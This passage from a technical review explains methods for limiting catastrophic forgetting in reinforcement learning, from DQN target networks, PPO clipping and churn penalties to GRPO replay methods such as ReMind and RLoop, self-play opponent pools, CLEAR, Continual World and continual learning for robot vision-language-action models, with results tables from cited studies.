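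The second protection is the target network. DQN trains each value estimate towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Both estimates come from the same weights, so raising one can raise the other. Suppose both start at 0, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the states are so similar that every update moves both estimates equally. The target then stays above the estimate until both reach 100, even if no such return is possible. To limit this, DQN computes the targets with a separate copy of the network, which it refreshes only every 10,000 updates. In the example, the current state's estimate can then rise only to 1 before the next refresh. In the meantime, DQN can correct the next state's estimate by training on experience from that state.

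Using a target network slows learning. The effect of a reward spreads back about one step per refresh, so with 10,000 updates between refreshes, a reward 20 steps away may need some 200,000 updates to affect the first step. Refreshing too often can make value estimates grow beyond any possible return, while refreshing too rarely makes learning slow even though the estimates look normal.

Mnih and colleagues tested the replay buffer and the target network in 2015. In Breakout, their agent scored 317 points with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without the replay buffer and 3 with neither. These scores reflect learning in general, not just retention. Fedus and colleagues found strong interference in agents that had both parts, so the two together are not enough to prevent it.

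### The clipped update of PPO

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several updates on it and then discards it. With no old data to train on, it limits how far each batch can move the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it, and let A be the action's advantage, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. PPO maximises the average of

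min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A],

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a good action that started at 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%, and a bad one gets none once it falls to 8%.

The limit is proportional to an action's current probability, so rare actions can gain the least probability per batch. If each batch could raise a probability by at most 20%, an action would need at least 35 successful batches to go from 0.1% to 50%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit, typically to 28%, which reduces the minimum to 26 batches. Researchers can check whether ε is set well by tracking the share of clipped actions and the change in the policy per batch. If ε is too small, PPO clips many actions early in each batch and the score rises slowly, while too large a value can let the policy change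 abruptly and the score may collapse.

Clipping applies only to actions in the current batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* points out that an update can stay within the limit for those actions and still change the policy by more than the limit in other states, including states the agent trained on earlier.

### Penalising policy churn

The same paper proposes a remedy called CHAIN. At each update it draws a second batch of states and penalises changes to the network's outputs there:

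total loss = usual loss + λ × average of [Q(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a)]².

Q_previous is the network as it was one update earlier. Because it changes with every update, the penalty slows drift but doesn't limit the total. Changes of 0.01 per update can still add up to 10 over 1,000 updates. A similar term can help stabilize the policy.

CHAIN improved PPO's scores on most of the simulated walking and control tasks in the paper. The benefit was large for big networks, which also had more churn. With networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average return after 10 million steps from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged running task and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid one. For two algorithms that learn both a policy and value estimates, penalising policy changes often helped, but penalising value changes helped only slightly. The paper suggests that the target network was already damping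 changes in the value estimates.

The penalty needs extra computation for the second batch. One way to set λ is to adjust it during training so that the penalty stays at a fixed fraction of the usual loss, between 2% and 10% in these experiments. If λ is too large, churn falls but learning slows and the agent may explore less. The evidence consists of scores and churn measurements, which do not show whether the agents kept skills they would otherwise have lost.

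In 2025, Hongyao Tang, Glen Berseth and others applied the churn penalty to agents whose tasks change, and found that it helped preserve plasticity. MCPO, a 2026 method for language models, similarly penalises drift on prompts the model has already mastered.

### The penalty towards a reference policy

A reference penalty limits total drift because its anchor is fixed, unlike the churn penalty's. The reference copy takes up memory, and training must compute its probabilities for every sampled answer. A strong penalty also keeps good but rare answers rare, as in the earlier example with three answers.

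A penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of the model protects only what that copy could already do. If a model starts with a 5% success rate on a prompt and reaches 90%, the penalty pulls it back towards 5%. Shen and colleagues tested penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, both weights reduced how much the model learned, and it still forgot more than when it replayed its own correct answers. In programming, where the original model could already solve most problems at least once in 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply reduced the improvement in accuracy.

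On mathematics tasks, ordinary training collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above. The penalty also did not consistently prevent this collapse, whereas replay kept training stable at 6 × 10⁻⁶.

A sensible approach is to start with a small penalty weight and raise it only if the model loses abilities it had before the run. If the weight is too large, the reward levels off early while the policy stays close to the reference. If it is too small, pass@k at large k falls below the original model's.

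### Why GRPO gives no reward gradient on a mastered prompt

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. If seven of eight answers are right, the average is 0.875, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.125 and the wrong one has −0.875. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. Prompts with mixed results still change the shared weights, which may make the model worse at the prompt it was answering correctly, and nothing in the reward-based update counteracts this.

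Such damage does not always occur. Cui and colleagues trained models on three problems in turn. After training on the second and third problems, a model with 2 billion parameters still answered the first correctly in all 16 attempts, while a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 16 correct answers to 11.

The gradient from a prompt returns once the model starts to fail on it. At a 99% success rate, a group of eight answers has an 8% chance of containing a wrong one, and at 90% the chance is 57%. But the prompt has to come up again in training first. In the experiments of Qin and colleagues, which used 123,000 prompts and batches of 256, a full pass through the data takes about 480 updates.

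The missing gradient is only part of the explanation. When Shen and colleagues included the answers from all-correct groups and compared ordered and shuffled training again, the original order still caused more forgetting in all six cases.

They also tried to restore the gradient by replacing the group average with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for that prompt. If that average is 0.9 and all eight new answers are right, each gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of zero. On programming problems, this raised accuracy and preserved some of the coverage that ordinary GRPO lost, but the model still forgot more than with replay. With eight answers per visit to a prompt, a window of 64 rewards takes eight visits to fill, so the method suits small sets of prompts.

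### ReMind: reviewing mastered prompts

ReMind, the method of Qin and colleagues, brings mastered prompts back on a schedule:

1. When all eight answers to a new prompt are right, the prompt joins a queue with a probability of 25%. The queue stores the prompt but not the answers.
2. Every fifth batch takes up to 10% of its prompts from the front of the queue, in place of new ones. For a batch of 256, that is 25 prompts.
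3. The current model writes fresh answers to them, and the usual GRPO update follows.
4. A prompt leaves the queue if all its answers are right. Otherwise it goes to the back for another review.

Reviews make up about 2% of training prompts and do not increase the number of sampled answers. They took about 3% of the running time.

Qin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks of questions about images. The average score was 57.88 before training, 60.25 after ordinary GRPO and 64.06 with ReMind. The gains ranged from 9.8 points on one set of visual mathematics problems to 0.1 on a test of general image understanding. With either method, the model solved about 500 validation problems at some point, but it no longer solved about 190 of them with GRPO and about 155 with ReMind.

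The ablations vary how much the model reviews and which prompts it reviews.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without review | 60.25 |
| ReMind, about 1% of prompts | 62.98 |
| ReMind, about 2% (default) | 64.06 |
| ReMind, about 4% | 63.19 |
| ReMind, about 10% | 62.83 |
| 2% of every batch instead of 10% of every fifth | 63.70 |
| Six right answers out of eight count as mastery | 63.57 |
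| Prompts that passed a review can return later | 63.78 |
| Random choice among mastered prompts, about 2% | 62.40 |
| Random choice among all earlier prompts, about 2% | 62.92 |

Randomly revisiting earlier prompts produced 70% of the full gain, slightly more than randomly revisiting mastered ones. The queue added the remaining 1.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing some prompts again soon, whether or not the model had mastered them. Ordinary GRPO reached only 49.7% on the validation problems after two full passes through the data, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

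The size of the effect is surprising because only reviews with both right and wrong answers produce a reward gradient, and at the 21% rate in Qin and colleagues' log, these make up about 0.4% of all training prompts. Three further ReMind runs scored between 64.16 and 64.21, so that result is stable, but the comparison uses a single GRPO run. If that run scored unusually low, the true gain is smaller. ReMind also improved two other training methods, raising DAPO from 61.02 to 64.46 and VCRL, which favours prompts with mixed results, from 63.42 to 64.96.

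ReMind has to detect a decline early, because once the model almost never solves a prompt, the prompt keeps returning to the queue but the model learns nothing from it.

### RLoop: fine-tuning on answers from many checkpoints

RLoop, which Zeng and colleagues propose, lets the model forget during reinforcement learning but saves what it found along the way. Each round has three steps:

1. Run reinforcement learning for 200 updates from the current starting policy, and save the answers it produces at different points.
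2. Keep the right answers to hard problems, meaning those the model solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts during this phase.
3. Return to the weights from the start of the round and fine-tune them on these answers. The result is the starting policy for the next round.

The saved answers come from policies that may each have solved different problems, so the fine-tuned model can learn a combination of solutions that no single policy retained. Returning to the earlier weights also undoes any damage from reinforcement learning.

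Zeng and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters for three rounds and compared the result with an ordinary run of 600 updates. They chose checkpoints by their score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. AIME 2024 was also one of the four test sets, so the table includes averages without it.

| Score, % | Original model | Ordinary training | RLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, four benchmarks | 16.80 | 31.50 | 34.35 |
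| Pass@32, four benchmarks | 47.62 | 48.29 | 55.73 |
| Average accuracy, without AIME | 13.73 | 31.65 | 33.27 |
| Pass@32, without AIME | 47.94 | 43.28 | 49.86 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 9% in accuracy and over 15% in pass@32. These are relative gains, equal to 2.9 and 7.4 percentage points. Without AIME, the accuracy gain shrinks to 1.6 points, but pass@32 is still 6.6 points higher than after ordinary training and slightly higher than the original model's.

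Within each 200-update phase of RLoop, the model forgot about as much as in ordinary training, but it forgot much less from one round to the next, as the method intends. RLoop also avoided a collapse that ended the ordinary run at around 750 updates. The comparison does not separate the effects of returning to earlier weights, selecting hard problems and fine-tuning on correct answers, so it is unclear which of these steps a simpler method could leave out.

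The fine-tuning takes little time compared with reinforcement learning, but it requires storing the answers and choosing the length of each phase. Accuracy peaks and falls well before the end of a phase that is too long, while a phase that is too short will probably yield few new solutions to hard problems.

### Replay of stored answers

Replay can also run alongside reinforcement learning, without separate rounds. Shen and colleagues store every right answer the model produces and maximise

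usual GRPO objective + 0.1 × average log-probability of a batch of stored answers.

The second term gives a gradient even if the model no longer produces a correct answer itself, so it can recover a solution that ReMind would have lost.

The method chooses which prompts to replay by giving each a weight of 1 minus its most recent success rate. A prompt that the model last solved in one of eight attempts is seven times as likely to be replayed as one it solved in seven of eight, and a prompt it solved every time has a weight of zero. After a replay, the prompt's weight drops to zero and recovers over one pass through the data, which keeps the same few prompts from dominating. The method therefore favours prompts that the model rarely solves, while ReMind checks prompts that the model seems to have mastered.

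The table compares ordinary GRPO with replay for six of the eight combinations of model and subject that they tested.

| Problems and model | Pass@1, GRPO → replay (%) | Pass@64, GRPO → replay (%) | Unrecovered loss, GRPO → replay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 → 96.6 | 98.0 → 100 | 5.7 → 2.4 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
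| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 → 25.5 | 54.0 → 62.7 | 9.6 → 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

Replay improved coverage in all eight combinations and reduced forgetting in seven. The exception was the number puzzles. On these, the share of prompts with a reward gradient soon fell to zero under ordinary GRPO, while replay allowed the model to keep learning.

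With replay, pass@64 still ended between 0.9 and 2.9 points below the original model's in all six mathematics and programming combinations. Replay also limited new learning in these subjects. For the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, the attained gain fell from 28.2 to 22.1 points, although the reduction in forgetting more than offset this. Both methods made the same number of updates, but replay used more training data in each one because it added a replay batch, which in most settings was half as large as the batch of new answers. It did not need to generate these extra answers.

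Earlier replay methods mainly aimed to get more learning out of each answer. ExGRPO reuses correct answers from earlier in the run, RePO revisits answers from early in training, and RLEP uses answers from a much later checkpoint of another run. In Qin and colleagues' tests on the eight image benchmarks, these methods scored 61.16, 62.02 and 61.48 respectively, all above GRPO but below ReMind. MCPO, which penalizes drift, scored 61.30. Even random review with fresh answers did better than these four methods. On text-only mathematics, ReMind's lead over ExGRPO was smaller, at 52.61 to 51.38. The image comparison does not settle whether fresh or stored answers work better, because ReMind's developers ran it and did not include Shen and colleagues' method.

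Repeatedly reinforcing the same few stored answers may make a model's solutions less varied. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) replays a stored answer only when the current model is less likely to produce it than the original model was, which protects what the model could do at the start. *DyJR* (2026) protects what the model has learned recently. It keeps only recent correct answers and uses them as a moving reference for the policy, without rewarding them again.

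Another option is to store experience outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a frozen language model memories of past attempts, each with an estimate Q of its usefulness. When the model uses a memory and receives reward r, the estimate changes by α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. For a new task, the system first finds memories of similar tasks and then favours those with high estimates. On four sets of agent tasks and difficult questions, the share of tasks solved at least once was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than with the best competing memory system. New learning cannot overwrite what the frozen weights store, but the model's behaviour can still get worse if the system starts retrieving less useful memories.

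### Past opponents in self-play

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. The rules stay the same, but the opponent changes as the agent learns, and the agent can forget how to beat strategies that its current copy no longer uses. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, an agent that always plays rock learns to beat itself by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, yet the agent makes no overall progress. Its win rate against its current copy stays near 50% throughout, so the problem doesn't show up in that number.

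The usual remedy is to keep training the agent against past versions of itself. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play in StarCraft II the same year, trained against a league of opponents. Its main agents played 35% of their games against current versions of themselves and 50% against past players in the league. Most of the rest were against strong past opponents, including ones they had forgotten how to beat.

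AlphaStar chose harder opponents more often, for example by making the chance of a match proportional to (1 − win rate)². An opponent that the agent beat 30% of the time was then 49 times as likely to be chosen as one it beat 90% of the time. Shen and colleagues choose prompts for replay in a similar way. In AlphaStar's tests, agents trained with plain self-play were strong but more likely to lose to their own past versions.

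Past opponents take up storage, and the agent learns little from playing those it beats easily. Playing past opponents too often slows its adaptation to new strategies, but if it plays them too rarely, its win rate against old versions falls while it still seems to be improving.

A later alternative to a pool of opponents is to penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy. DeepMind's DeepNash used this method to reach expert human level in the board game Stratego in 2022. The penalty stops the strategies from cycling, so training converges. The resulting policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

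### Choosing a method

The first step is to confirm the forgetting by repeatedly testing old and new checkpoints on the same states or prompts. The choice of method then depends on the kind of agent and how much of the old skill is left.

1. For an agent that learns action values, check whether the replay buffer still contains the situations in which play has got worse. If it doesn't, enlarge it or reserve part of it for older experience. If the value estimates are unstable, refresh the target network less often.
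2. For a PPO agent, try a lower learning rate or fewer updates per batch. If behaviour still changes too much in states outside the batch, add a churn penalty and check that the agent actually retains more of its old skills.
3. For a language model that still solves the old prompts most of the time, start by replacing about 2% of new prompts with a random choice of earlier ones. This costs almost nothing and produced most of ReMind's gain. A review queue is worth adding if it does better than random review in repeated runs.
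4. If the model has stopped producing right answers to prompts it used to solve, fresh attempts will rarely help. Replay stored right answers with a small weight, and watch whether new learning slows down.
5. If accuracy repeatedly peaks and then falls, try RLoop. Start a new round near the peak, using right answers from the whole phase.
6. If the main concern is abilities that the original model already had, try a small reference penalty. It is a poor way to protect skills learned during the run.
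7. In self-play, reserve about a fifth of the games for past versions, and track the lowest win rate against any of them as well as the average.
8. If the weights must not change, use an external memory and test whether the system still retrieves useful entries as it grows.

Each method should be compared with an ordinary run that uses the same number of generated answers or steps of play, with several random seeds for both. For language models, the comparison should include accuracy, coverage and the share of old prompts that the model still solves, because a method can improve one of these and worsen another. Most evidence for the language-model methods comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so settings such as the 2% review share are only starting points for larger models.

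## Limiting forgetting when reinforcement learning tasks follow one another

An agent that learns several reinforcement learning tasks in turn is exposed to both kinds of forgetting. It also has to collect its own training data for each task, starting with a policy it learned for an earlier one. If that policy leads away from the new reward, as in the grid experiment of Kaplanis and colleagues, the agent may collect little useful data. Old data are also harder to replace than within a single run, because a task's environment may no longer be available once the task has ended. For example, a factory may have stopped making the part that a robot used to assemble.

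Even if an old task returns, a damaged policy may no longer reach the states where it used to perform well. As in the earlier example of a 20-move sequence, small losses of reliability compound over many steps, so the agent may rarely earn the reward even though most of its moves are still right. A supervised learner would get a useful error signal from every old example.

### CLEAR

Replay is less straightforward in reinforcement learning than in image classification, where stored labels stay correct. An outdated policy chose the stored actions, and the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja et al., 2019) introduced CLEAR, which corrects for the difference between the old and current policies. CLEAR trains on an equal mix of new and stored experience and does not need information about when the task changes.

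The correction is an existing method called V-trace. Let μ be the policy that chose a stored action, π the current policy, and ρ the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s), with a cap that is often 1. For a single step, the target for the value estimate V(s) is

V(s) + ρ[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. If the old policy took the action 50% of the time and the current one would take it 10% of the time, ρ is 0.2, and the stored outcome moves the target only a fifth as far. The full version looks several steps ahead and multiplies the ratios along the way. Ten ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, so the later part of a stored episode has little influence once the policy has drifted.

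CLEAR therefore also limits the drift, with two extra losses on stored experience:

KL(μ‖π) and [V(s) − V_stored(s)]².

The first loss clones the stored behaviour, and the second keeps each value estimate near its old level. Like SELF's penalty on KL(π₀‖π), the first loss rises sharply if the agent abandons an action it used to rely on. Cloning also preserves poor behaviour from the start of each task, but Rolnick and colleagues expect this to matter less as more of the buffer comes from better policies.

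"Experience Replay for Continual Learning" tested CLEAR on three tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D environments, rotating between them during training. The scores below are average rewards over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as forgetting.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network per task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
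| One network, all tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with stored experience only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

One network trained on all three tasks at once learned them about as well as three separate networks, so the performance lost in sequential training came from the order of the data. CLEAR recovered most of the lost performance, and replay without cloning recovered somewhat less.

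Training on new experience as well as stored experience kept CLEAR able to learn new tasks. When Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence, CLEAR learned it equally well each time. An agent that trained only on stored experience did worse the later the task came, because the task then made up a smaller part of the buffer. With a buffer that held only about one in 200 of all past steps, CLEAR forgot slightly more but scored almost as well as with a larger buffer.

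The results on a sequence of six Atari games are less clear. CLEAR beat Progress & Compress, a method that uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to merge each new task into a shared network, in three games and lost to it in the other three. A network with no protection against forgetting beat EWC in four games and every other method in one. It forgot badly but relearned quickly whenever a game came back, which raised its score because scores were averaged over all of training. For a robot that must perform an old task correctly on the first attempt, the score just before practice on that task resumes is a better measure.

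### How long old experience lasts in a buffer

CLEAR fills its buffer by reservoir sampling, so every past step is equally likely to be in it. Most other off-policy algorithms, which can learn from an older policy's data, use a first-in, first-out buffer. If such a buffer holds M steps, all from an old task, then after n steps on a new task the old task's share of the buffer is 1 − n/M, until it reaches zero. The table compares the two rules for a buffer of one million steps when the new task begins after one million steps on the old one.

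| Steps on the new task | Old share, first-in, first-out | Old share, reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 75% | 80% |
| 750,000 | 25% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 50% |
| 9,000,000 | 0% | 10% |

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular spaces, then in diagonal spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally in parallel ones, with 500,000 steps for each. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which had a first-in, first-out buffer of one million steps, with PPO, which discards old data, and Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment.

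PPO and Drama lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million, after 750,000 steps on other tasks. By then the oldest data in its buffer came from step 250,000, so a quarter of the buffer was still from perpendicular parking, and the last of that data was gone by step 1.5 million.

The timing fits the buffer explanation well, but SAC differs from PPO in other ways. Varying only the size of SAC's buffer would be a more direct test. A buffer of two million steps, for example, would have kept all the perpendicular data until the end of the run.

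When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, all three agents did about as well as agents trained on one task each, so their networks were large enough to learn all four. When the tasks came one after another, adding EWC to PPO reduced forgetting only slightly. Average backward transfer was −0.90 without EWC and between −0.76 and −0.82 with it. A score of −1 would mean that an agent went from always parking successfully to never doing so.

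All three agents also did poorly at parallel parking, even when they trained on nothing else, so forgetting wasn't the cause. Nolle and colleagues had designed the reward for perpendicular spaces. It penalised a car for facing the opposite way in a parallel space, even though either direction should count as parked. After they changed the reward and retuned PPO's settings, PPO learned the task.

### Continual World and the case for measuring transfer

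*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers pay too much attention to forgetting and too little to whether old skills help an agent learn new ones. Its benchmark has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering a nail and closing a window. The agent goes through the sequence twice, with a million steps per task. It uses SAC with a separate output layer for each task, and normally empties its replay buffer when the task changes.

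Forgetting is backward transfer with its sign reversed, averaged over all the tasks. Forward transfer here measures how quickly the agent learns, rather than how well it does before training as in the supervised measure. If A is the average success rate during training on a task and A₀ is the average for a new network that learns only that task, then

forward transfer = (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

If a new network averages 0.5 and the experienced agent averages 0.6, forward transfer is 0.2. If the experienced agent averages 0.2 instead, forward transfer is −0.6.

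The table gives the main results from 20 runs per method. The success rate just after training equals final success plus forgetting.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
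| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |
| All tasks at once, with rescaled rewards | 0.65 | – | – | – |

The weight penalties almost eliminated forgetting, but agents trained with them learned new tasks more slowly than new networks did. PackNet, which freezes part of the network after each task, was the only method that retained old tasks without this slowdown. But its forward transfer was well below 0.46, the benchmark's estimate of what an agent could gain by starting each task from the most helpful earlier one.

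Forward transfer fell for every method on the second pass through the tasks, from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet and from 0.32 to 0.08 without protection against forgetting, even though the agents had already learned every task once. Exploration partly explains the drop. After a switch, SAC fills its empty buffer by acting at random, and training on those first samples damages a policy that may already be good. Keeping the old buffer or exploring with the current policy improved transfer when the next task was the same as the previous one.

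Forgetting still matters for transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues also tested sequences of three tasks in which the first helped with the third. Training on an unhelpful second task reduced that benefit, even with PackNet.

The poor result for full replay is surprising given CLEAR's results. SAC trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate their value. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that replay hurts because it forces the critic to fit the values of every task at once. They got better results with EWC when they protected only the actor. Dilution of new experience may also contribute. Halfway through the twentieth task, only 2.6% of stored steps come from that task, whereas CLEAR always takes half of its training data from new experience.

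PackNet required the task's identity and, to divide up its weights, the number of tasks to come. A deployed agent may not have this information. The researchers also chose each method's settings to maximise final success over the whole sequence. Meinert and colleagues point out that tuning over a complete lifetime can use information that an agent with only one life would not have. Nolle and colleagues tuned their parking agents on the first task alone, which is closer to real use.

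The agents in Continual World observe 12 numbers, such as the coordinates of the gripper and nearby objects. Two later benchmarks test agents that learn from images. CORA, from 2021, includes sequences of Atari games and household tasks, and COOM, from 2023, uses 3D scenes built on the game Doom.

### Fine-tuned agents that forget what lies ahead

An agent can lose a pre-trained skill before it reaches the part of a new task that needs it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk et al., 2024) divides a task's states into "close" ones, which the agent encounters from the start, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones.

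A pre-trained agent may lose its skill in the far states in two situations. In the first, it knows only those states, like a robot that can pick up objects but has to open a drawer first. In the second, it is an imperfect copy of an expert that could play the whole game, and its small errors add up and keep it from reaching those states.

The researchers compared four remedies. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both penalise KL(π*‖π), where π* is the pretrained policy and π is the current one. Behavioural cloning applies the penalty on stored states from pretraining, while kickstarting applies it on states the agent currently visits. The other two remedies are EWC and episodic memory, which here means keeping pretraining examples in the replay buffer. The researchers did not apply any of the four to the critic.

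| Environment | What the pre-trained agent could do | Fine-tuning without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Play from the start, for about 5,000 points | Got worse and did not recover | Kickstarting was best, at over 10,000 points, then cloning; EWC got worse after some training |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Play from Room 7 onwards | Lost skill in Room 7 and only partly regained it | Cloning was best; EWC learned faster than no protection but levelled off lower |
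| Robot task with four stages | Complete the last two stages | Did no better than training from scratch | Cloning was best, then episodic memory, then EWC |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7. By then, their success rate in that room had dropped considerably, except when they were trained with cloning or EWC, which kept it close to the pre-trained level.

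The best remedy depended on where the pre-trained policy was reliable. In NetHack, the policy already played the early levels well, so kickstarting gave the agent good behaviour to imitate from the start. In the other two environments, the policy had not been trained on the early states. Kickstarting failed completely there because it made the agent copy meaningless behaviour in those states and did not help in the far states. Deeper in NetHack, kickstarting also did poorly at preserving the agent's ability to solve box-pushing puzzles that it did not meet early in fine-tuning, whereas cloning kept training the agent on them.

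In the robot task, the agent trained with cloning completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, which requires an average success rate of about 95% per stage. Without protection against forgetting, the agent's success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps, although it still gave high probability to correct actions in some states. When it eventually relearned that stage, it found a different solution, so it gained little from its pretraining.

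These results are a strong reason to test far states separately during fine-tuning, if a simulator can start episodes there. An agent should not always preserve its old policy, because copying a poor one prevents improvement. The study did not test networks with more than a billion parameters or low-rank adapters (LoRA).

### Whether similar tasks cause less forgetting

Learning one task can make an agent forget a similar one. In the parking experiment, PPO lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking after training on spaces whose angle differed by only 25°.

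In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted online in 2026, Graham (2023) looked for a general relationship between task similarity and forgetting. An agent trained for 2,500 episodes to find a short path across a network of connected points, trained for another 2,500 on an altered version, and then returned to the first network. Over 100 trials at each of three network sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone on forgetting.

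A null result like this can mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment could not detect one. To support the first reading, the study would need a confidence interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter. This experiment may have been unable to detect an effect for several reasons. Results varied widely between trials, and few pairs of networks were very similar or very different. The agent also chose its actions partly at random during testing, and Graham measured forgetting as the absolute difference in path length, so an improvement counted as forgetting. If path lengths vary randomly with a standard deviation of 100 steps, an unchanged agent will show 113 steps of apparent forgetting on average.

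Forgetting may also not rise or fall steadily with task similarity. In supervised networks, Sebastian Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that forgetting was greatest when tasks were moderately similar, a pattern that a test for a steady rise or fall could miss. Graham's agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores values in a table, so updating one entry did not directly change the others. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about neural networks, where shared weights cause much of the forgetting.

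### Robots that start from large pre-trained models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Pretraining gives them broad abilities, so they have more to preserve than a new network but may also need to change less.

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO and LoRA to train VLAs on sequences of simulated robot tasks. There was almost no forgetting on three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, even with no special protection against it. On one set, the method reached an average success rate of 81.2%, compared with 85.8% for training on all the tasks together. EWC reached only 66.1%, because it slowed new learning when there was little forgetting to prevent. Success on tasks left out of training rose by 3 to 6 points across the three sets.

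They then changed one part of the method at a time. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in a task's success rate from its level just after training on that task.

| Version | Final success (%) | Change from starting model (points) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 81.2 | +24.3 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | −27.0 | 78.7 |
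| Training all weights instead of using LoRA | 7.3 | −49.6 | 40.9 |
| A 12-million-parameter network instead of the large model | 13.1 | −53.7 | 11.4 |

The small network's success rate fell by 53.7 points overall, but its forgetting score is misleadingly low because it excludes any skill at a task that was lost before training on that task began. For a pre-trained robot, comparing the final model with the starting model is therefore also important.

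Forgetting stayed below one point when Hu and colleagues raised the LoRA adapter's rank from 32 to 512, so LoRA's benefit did not depend on training very few weights. Training all the weights changed them about ten times as much as LoRA did, by one measure of the total change, which may be why it caused more forgetting.

The starting models already succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts, so these experiments mostly refined existing skills. They do not show that the same method would prevent forgetting if a robot had to learn very different behaviour. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also notes that some earlier studies fine-tuned the base model on every task before the sequence began, which is impossible if future tasks are unknown.

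Kim and colleagues instead used demonstrations only from tasks the robot had already reached. In their method, a large model proposes a movement and a small actor adjusts it. The actor and its critic carry over from one task to the next. The critic trains only on the current task, because a few stored episodes would be too few to keep its old estimates reliable. To preserve old skills, the actor learns to reproduce its earlier outputs on the last 20 to 100 episodes of each previous task.

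On two sequences of real assembly tasks, this method reduced the robot's practice time on later tasks by 31% to 68.5%, compared with training a new actor and critic each time. Average success on earlier tasks stayed at about 97%. However, the method retrained the large model at every stage on all the demonstrations so far, so the result depends on keeping the demonstrations as well as the stored episodes.

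Other robots learn by imitating demonstrations, without trial and error. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a sequence of ten real tasks caused severe forgetting, while replay gave good results. Even a large pre-trained model can forget if the replay buffer is too small. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) reports that, with 1,000 stored memories in total, a vision-language-action model forgot more than a smaller policy trained from scratch, with forgetting scores of 0.12 and 0.05 respectively. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning but rewards movements for matching demonstrations, so the robot does not have to practise. It reports a 22% gain in average success over supervised fine-tuning on LIBERO.

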